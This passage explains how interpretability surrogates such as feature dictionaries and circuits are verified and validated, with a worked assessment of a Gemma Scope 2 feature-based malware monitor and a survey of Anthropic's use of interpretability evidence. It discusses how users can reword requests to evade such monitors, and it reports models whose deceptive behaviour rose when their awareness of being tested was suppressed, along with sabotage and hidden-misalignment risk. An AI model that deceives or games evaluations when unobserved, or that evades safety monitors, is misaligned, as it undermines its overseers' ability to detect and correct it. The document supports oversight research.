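Researchers can also ask a verifier to compare a circuit with the network directly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small image networks:

1. Feed the same image to the full network and to a copy in which only the circuit is active.
2. Ask the verifier to prove that the two sets of output scores stay within a tolerance for every image in a small region around some reference images.
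3. Starting with the whole network as the circuit, try removing each component in turn, and leave it out only if the proof still succeeds.

They compared this with the usual approach, which follows the same steps but checks only sampled images. The components in the table are neurons for the digits and image filters for the rest. The third column gives the share of circuits found by sampling that matched the network throughout the region, which all of the proved circuits do by construction.

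| Images | Components, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that held | Time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second each, but most failed on at least one image very close to those they came from. The proved circuits needed at most a few more components. Their guarantee covers only images in the chosen regions.

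A proof that a circuit's outputs match the network's also does not identify the mechanism. Hadad and colleagues give a logic network with six components whose output always equals its second input. One circuit consists of a single component that copies that input. Another uses two different components, one carrying the first input and one carrying a combination of both inputs. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, yet they share no components and suggest different explanations.

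*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee against a different weakness, which is that small changes to the examples used to find a circuit can change the circuit. It repeats the search on many random subsets of the examples and leaves out components on which the results disagree. The final circuit provably stays the same under edits to up to a certain number of examples, though it could still be wrong.

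### Bounds for dictionaries and transcoders

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied surrogate verification to language models. They examined how far a sparse dictionary or transcoder can depart from the layer it represents when someone rewords a sentence. Their verifier propagates a whole region of activations through the layer and the surrogate together and bounds the largest difference in any single activation.

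For the first layers of GPT-2's dictionary, the bound was below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording caused in the network itself. The bound grew in later layers, where deliberate searches for bad cases also found larger errors, so a loose verifier could not be the whole explanation. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-2, but the method also worked on individual surrogates for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

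Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 dictionary for layer 6 to keep its error small throughout such regions. The guaranteed bound fell by about 90%, and the dictionary used fewer features. Even so, they could prove that only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest after rewording. Even a perfect surrogate would show some of this instability, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of sentences when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

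The guarantee also covers only activations inside the checked regions. Present verifiers can't follow a set of sentences through the whole network, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from the activations of sampled rewordings. An unsampled rewording might fall outside it. They propose verifying the network block by block, proving that everything leaving one block lies inside the region already checked for the next. For layer 6, the region they could handle was about five times too small.

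These bounds don't extend past the surrogate's own layer, which is enough for some uses. If a safety monitor blocks requests whenever a certain feature is active, amplification in later layers doesn't affect its decision. The monitor's designer needs to know whether the feature stays active when someone rewords the request, but the proof could not establish this for most of the strongest features.

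### Estimating rare failures

A weaker claim is that failures are rare for prompts from a stated source. If a surrogate matches the network on 65,536 prompts drawn at random from that source, Wilks's argument gives 95% confidence that they differ on fewer than about 1 prompt in 22,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in a billion would take 3 billion prompts, all matching.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center are looking for ways to estimate smaller probabilities with fewer runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimates how often a model outputs a particular token, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton found the true values by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs. The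 same methods could in principle estimate how often a surrogate and its network disagree.

One type of method searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for having chosen them deliberately. It did best in these tests, but it can miss a hard-to-find trigger, such as a password, and give an estimated probability of zero. The other type fits a distribution to the activations and extrapolates to rare values. One such method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 runs supply 4.3 billion artificial cases. This assumes that the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

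Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison without an adjustment that Wu and Hilton had made using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The search methods often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest outputs. Recombining parts usually gave estimates that were too high. Their own method approaches the rare output in stages, much as one can find a probability of one in a million by multiplying six chances of one in ten. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low. If underestimating a danger is much worse than a false alarm, recombining parts is the better choice because it usually overestimates.

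In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how each layer changes the mean, spread and shape of the activation distribution, without running any inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the typical error was under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. The networks had random weights, and the accompanying theorems bound the average error over such networks. Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key open challenge.

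### Can bounds become useful for large models?

The case against worst-case bounds is that they assume errors line up as badly as possible, which makes the bounds looser with each added layer. Every attempt to extend them through a whole language model has met this problem, which accounts for the constant of $10^{264}$, the crosscoder's vacuous bounds and the compounding errors in compact proofs. A verifier also needs a precisely defined set of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a photograph, and nobody has defined the set of all harmful requests.

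Supporters can answer that a bound need not cover all possible activations, as the constant of 40 does in the invented example. If a verifier could prove that the slope stays below 5 throughout a small region containing both $y$ and $\hat{y}$, the score could shift by at most 2.5, less than the margin of 3. The proofs for image circuits depend on restricting the domain in this way. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

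Training can also make a network easier to certify. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to the same 45% accuracy, one with a Lipschitz constant of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8. Their 145-million-parameter language model, however, lost nearly half of its accuracy when they held the constant below 10. Developers are unlikely to accept such a loss in a commercial model. Retraining only the surrogate, as Ladner and Althoff did, preserves the model's performance but cannot make the model less sensitive.

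Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with guarantees about typical behaviour, treating errors with no known structure as random. This would remove most of the compounding, and Wu and colleagues do something similar for random networks. The risk is that training, or someone choosing prompts to defeat a monitor, may give the errors a structure that the calculation leaves out. Such an estimate could be good enough for accidental failures on ordinary prompts. A proof for one layer and a narrow set of inputs is more useful against an adversary, who can violate the bound only with inputs outside that set.

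## A credibility assessment for an interpretability surrogate

Before accepting a safety decision based on an interpretability surrogate, a reviewer would want a file of evidence like the one supporting a knee implant simulation. Google's Gemma Scope 2 is a good test case because anyone can download both the surrogates and the Gemma 3 language models they represent. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the surrogates' training and testing.

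This file covers one feature dictionary from the set. It has about 256,000 features and rewrites the activations at layer 40, roughly two-thirds of the way through the 27-billion-parameter chat model. Suppose a company uses this model as a coding assistant and wants to block requests for malware.

### Two contexts of use

For research, the context of use might read: "Researchers will use the dictionary to suggest features that may explain an answer, and will test each suggestion on the original model before reporting it." Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page similarly presents the tools as a way for researchers to examine the models.

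For the company, it might read: "The monitor will add up the activations of twelve features linked to malware and block any request whose total exceeds a threshold. Nothing else will check the requests that pass." A wrong suggestion costs a researcher an afternoon, but a missed request could put working malware in someone's hands. The model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a mistake are both much greater, so the company needs stronger evidence:

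| Evidence | Suggesting hypotheses | Only check for malware |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary error | Average error on ordinary text | Error in the twelve features under the hardest expected conditions |
| Feature labels | A reading of example texts | Measured rates of missed requests and false alarms |
| Domain | The prompts under study | Every language, length and tool the assistant accepts |
| Tests on the original model | After each suggestion | Before release and after every change |
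| Review | Colleagues | Independent reviewers with access to the model and data |

Researchers can slip from one use to the other without noticing. If they look for a feature linked to deception, find none and report that the model is not deceptive, for example, they are basing a safety claim on evidence meant for generating hypotheses. The claim would be weak because, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge, dictionaries completely miss some features that wider dictionaries capture.

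### The validation domain

McDougall and colleagues first trained dictionaries on text like that used to train Gemma 3. For the chat models, they trained these dictionaries further on conversations, using user prompts from two public collections and replies generated by Gemma. They measured the dictionaries' accuracy on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each. Unless they note otherwise, the test text resembles Gemma's original training text rather than conversations.

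| Condition | Published tests | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mostly ordinary text | Programming requests, some from people hiding their purpose |
| Languages | No separate accuracy figures by language | Any language a customer uses |
| Length | 1,024 tokens | Perhaps 50,000 tokens, including code files |
| Tools | No separate figures | Search results and program output |
| Model | The released Gemma 3 models | The company's own fine-tuned version |

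The two million tokens in the accuracy tests are a large sample, but none comes from late in a long conversation. The company could test accuracy under its own conditions or restrict the monitor to short requests in languages it has tested.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines one of these gaps by auditing Gemma Scope 2's feature labels across languages, scripts and rewordings. It mainly uses dictionaries of 16,384 features, but its main pattern also held at other widths. However, the test conditions separated cleanly from their baselines only when the researchers used the features at the last token, not when they averaged them over the text. The company would therefore have to validate its own way of adding up activations across a request.

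Software can exactly determine the model version, the length of a request and the tools in use, and can usually identify the language. For less obvious differences, the company could measure the dictionary's reconstruction error on each request and set a cutoff that only 1% of validation requests exceed. Out of 10,000 similar requests, 100 should exceed it, give or take about 10. If 150 do, the requests have almost certainly changed.

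A small reconstruction error does not show that a request is inside the domain. The dictionary may reproduce the activations well while a feature's label is wrong for the new kind of text, so people still need to read a sample of the requests that pass. The company also needs a fallback for requests outside the domain, which has to be a different monitor or a person. An engineer who doubts a surrogate's prediction can run the full-order model instead, but here the full network is already running, and its output does not show whether the request was malicious.

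Fine-tuning changes the network that produces the activations, so the company has to validate the monitor again. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier work at Google DeepMind suggesting that most features carry over from a base model to its chat version. This makes an old dictionary a good starting point, but even a few changed features could matter a great deal if they are among the twelve the monitor uses. The company should repeat the original tests and add new ones for whatever the fine-tuning was meant to change. It should also run the same tests after retraining the dictionary, because a feature number may have a different meaning in the new version.

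### Scores on the six PCMM elements

The scores below are this reference's judgement of the published evidence for the malware monitor. Another assessor might differ by a level, and unpublished tests at Google could raise some scores. Some elements need adapting. Oberkampf and colleagues anticipated this for geometry, and suggest judging an electrical model, for example, by the accuracy of its circuit diagram.

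| Element | Meaning here | Published evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | How much of the relevant information the dictionary represents | Many features at one layer, but some missing | 1 |
| Physics | Whether it uses the network's own calculations | Features fitted to recorded activations | 0 |
| Code verification | Tests on networks with known features | None among the paper's evaluations | 0 |
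| Solution verification | Difference between the dictionary and the network | Reconstruction error and change in prediction loss, mostly on ordinary text | 1 |
| Validation | Whether the labels hold for real requests | Automated label tests of limited relevance, and the audit across languages | 1 |
| Uncertainty | How much the results depend on training choices | Comparisons of width and sparsity, but none of random seeds | 0.5 |

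The validation score is generous. The label tests worked much like those of Hu and colleagues. The scores that McDougall and colleagues plot come from the 1-billion-parameter base model, not the 27-billion-parameter chat model. McDougall and colleagues also note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

The uncertainty score would be the easiest to raise. McDougall and colleagues released some dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point, so the company could check whether monitors built from them block the same requests. If the monitors often disagree, the choice of dictionary is a source of uncertainty.

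These scores are adequate for suggesting hypotheses, since researchers will test each hypothesis on the original model. Using a monitor as the only check corresponds to level 3 of the PCMM, and the dictionary scores at least two levels below that on every element. The company may have to fill these gaps itself, because the developers say in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that they have "deprioritized fundamental research" on such tools.

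### Is "fully empirical" a fair description?

The dictionary scores 0 for physics because its features are fitted to recorded activations. Researchers know every step of the network's calculation, but they can't derive from its equations how the features should behave on a new kind of text. A polynomial fitted to simulation runs would score 0 for the same reason.

Other interpretability surrogates deserve higher scores. An extracted circuit keeps the network's own weights, much as a reduced-order model keeps the original equations. A replacement model that substitutes transcoders for the MLPs but keeps attention is partly empirical, so it would score level 1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". Where that is true, researchers could use the neuron itself instead of the feature, and that part of the surrogate would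 no longer be an approximation.

At level 2, Oberkampf and colleagues allow engineers to calibrate a model's inputs but not its outputs, which would rule out the correction terms that make a local replacement model exact on one prompt. They also consider a model more predictive if it needs calibration only on component tests rather than on the whole system. McDougall and colleagues trained most of their surrogates to reproduce activations, then tuned a few to match the network's final predictions as well. Agreement with those predictions is therefore stronger evidence for the surrogates that were not tuned to match them.

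Researchers know the network exactly, so they can still measure the dictionary's error on any input and test any suggested mechanism. Those tests can raise the verification scores, but they do not justify using the dictionary to extrapolate.

### A margin for a monitored set of features

In the bracket example, the metal fails at 120 MPa whichever surrogate the engineer uses. The total activation of twelve features has no such failure point, and its scale may change when someone retrains the dictionary. The company has to find out from data which totals malicious requests produce.

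Suppose the company collects 59 malware requests from different writers, and the lowest total is 8.0. By Wilks's argument, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of requests from the same source score 8.0 or more. These requests are short and in English. In further tests, rewording or translating a request lowers the total by up to 1.5, and the assistant's instructions and tool output lower it by up to 1.0. The company therefore subtracts a margin of 2.5 from 8.0 and blocks anything above 5.5.

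With the margin, the company blocks more harmless requests, just as a safety margin makes an aircraft heavier. If 0.2% of harmless requests score above 8.0 and 3% score above 5.5, the company will block 3,000 of 100,000 harmless requests a day instead of 200.

Even if the allowances are right, up to 5% of malware requests may get through. To show with the same confidence that at most 0.1% score below the lowest total, the company would need 2,995 requests. These must be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of ten requests are not enough. The company also cannot reuse the requests it used to choose the twelve features, because choosing the features is a form of calibration. To set the allowances, it needs to run the complete assistant on pairs of requests that differ only in wording, language or surrounding text.

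None of this covers people who adapt their requests to evade the monitor. The company would have to ask skilled testers to try this, and the lowest total they reach would show only the minimum margin needed. If they can lower the totals for malicious requests to the level of harmless ones, no threshold will work and the company will need another kind of check.

### How Anthropic used interpretability evidence in 2026

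In its *system card* for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The accompanying sabotage risk report lists "exploratory" interpretability work among its evidence that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of it. Both descriptions are closer to the research context of use than to the malware monitor.

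Anthropic later used these methods routinely. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's work on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a feature dictionary on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The features had labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". The dictionary came from a snapshot taken late in training, so a reviewer would ask how much the model changed before release.

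Some of the evidence came from changing the model. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model's deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in earlier models. This is stronger evidence than a feature label because it measures an effect on the original model, though the suppression might also have disrupted something else.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each test transcript, and a judge rated from 1 to 10 how far the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its choices. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts were rated 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

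The 43% also depends on the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge catches 80% of real cases. If it also flags 10% of the other transcripts, the true share is 47%, but if it flags 30% of them, the true share is 26%. Measuring those rates would require transcripts in which researchers already know whether the awareness affected a choice, and such transcripts are hard to obtain. Until the rates are measured, the figure is better suited to choosing transcripts for closer study than to supporting a claim about risk.

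Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses its alignment assessment as one of four arguments that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The other three concern earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the actual training process. The report lists undetected evaluation awareness among its limitations. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. It attributes this change to disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to interpretability findings. The August report had already discussed the change.

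*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the August report's argument about misalignment. The three wrote it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and call it "relatively lightweight". They note that they lacked the level of access that Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators.

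Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. An engineering reviewer at the PCMM's level 3 would also expect others to have reproduced the important results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines the related problem of how far outsiders can verify what system cards report, and compares Anthropic's cards with those of OpenAI and Google.

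### Do engineering standards suit neural networks?

One could object that engineering standards assume smooth physics and stable systems. A slightly heavier load usually bends a beam slightly more, and the laws governing steel don't change from year to year. But changing a single word can alter a language model's answer, developers replace models every few months, and some users deliberately search for inputs that cause failures.

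Engineers deal with abrupt changes, such as buckling and shock waves, by testing on both sides of the change or by keeping the intended use away from it. Engineering systems also change, which is why aviation regulators tie the approval of a simulation to particular software versions and warn that small design changes can add up. Writing down the context of use, keeping calibration data separate from validation data and validating again after a change do not require the system to behave smoothly.

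The objection is much stronger against the numerical methods. For the wind tunnel, Roy and Oberkampf fitted a trend to the errors at a few tested conditions and extended it beyond them. Doing the same with prompts makes little sense when nobody knows which differences between prompts matter. Even interpolation is doubtful, because a prompt that resembles two tested ones may still produce a very different answer. A company can reasonably borrow the engineers' procedures, but it should rely on direct tests of the deployed model instead of error trends. It should also use a second, independent safeguard against people trying to evade the first.
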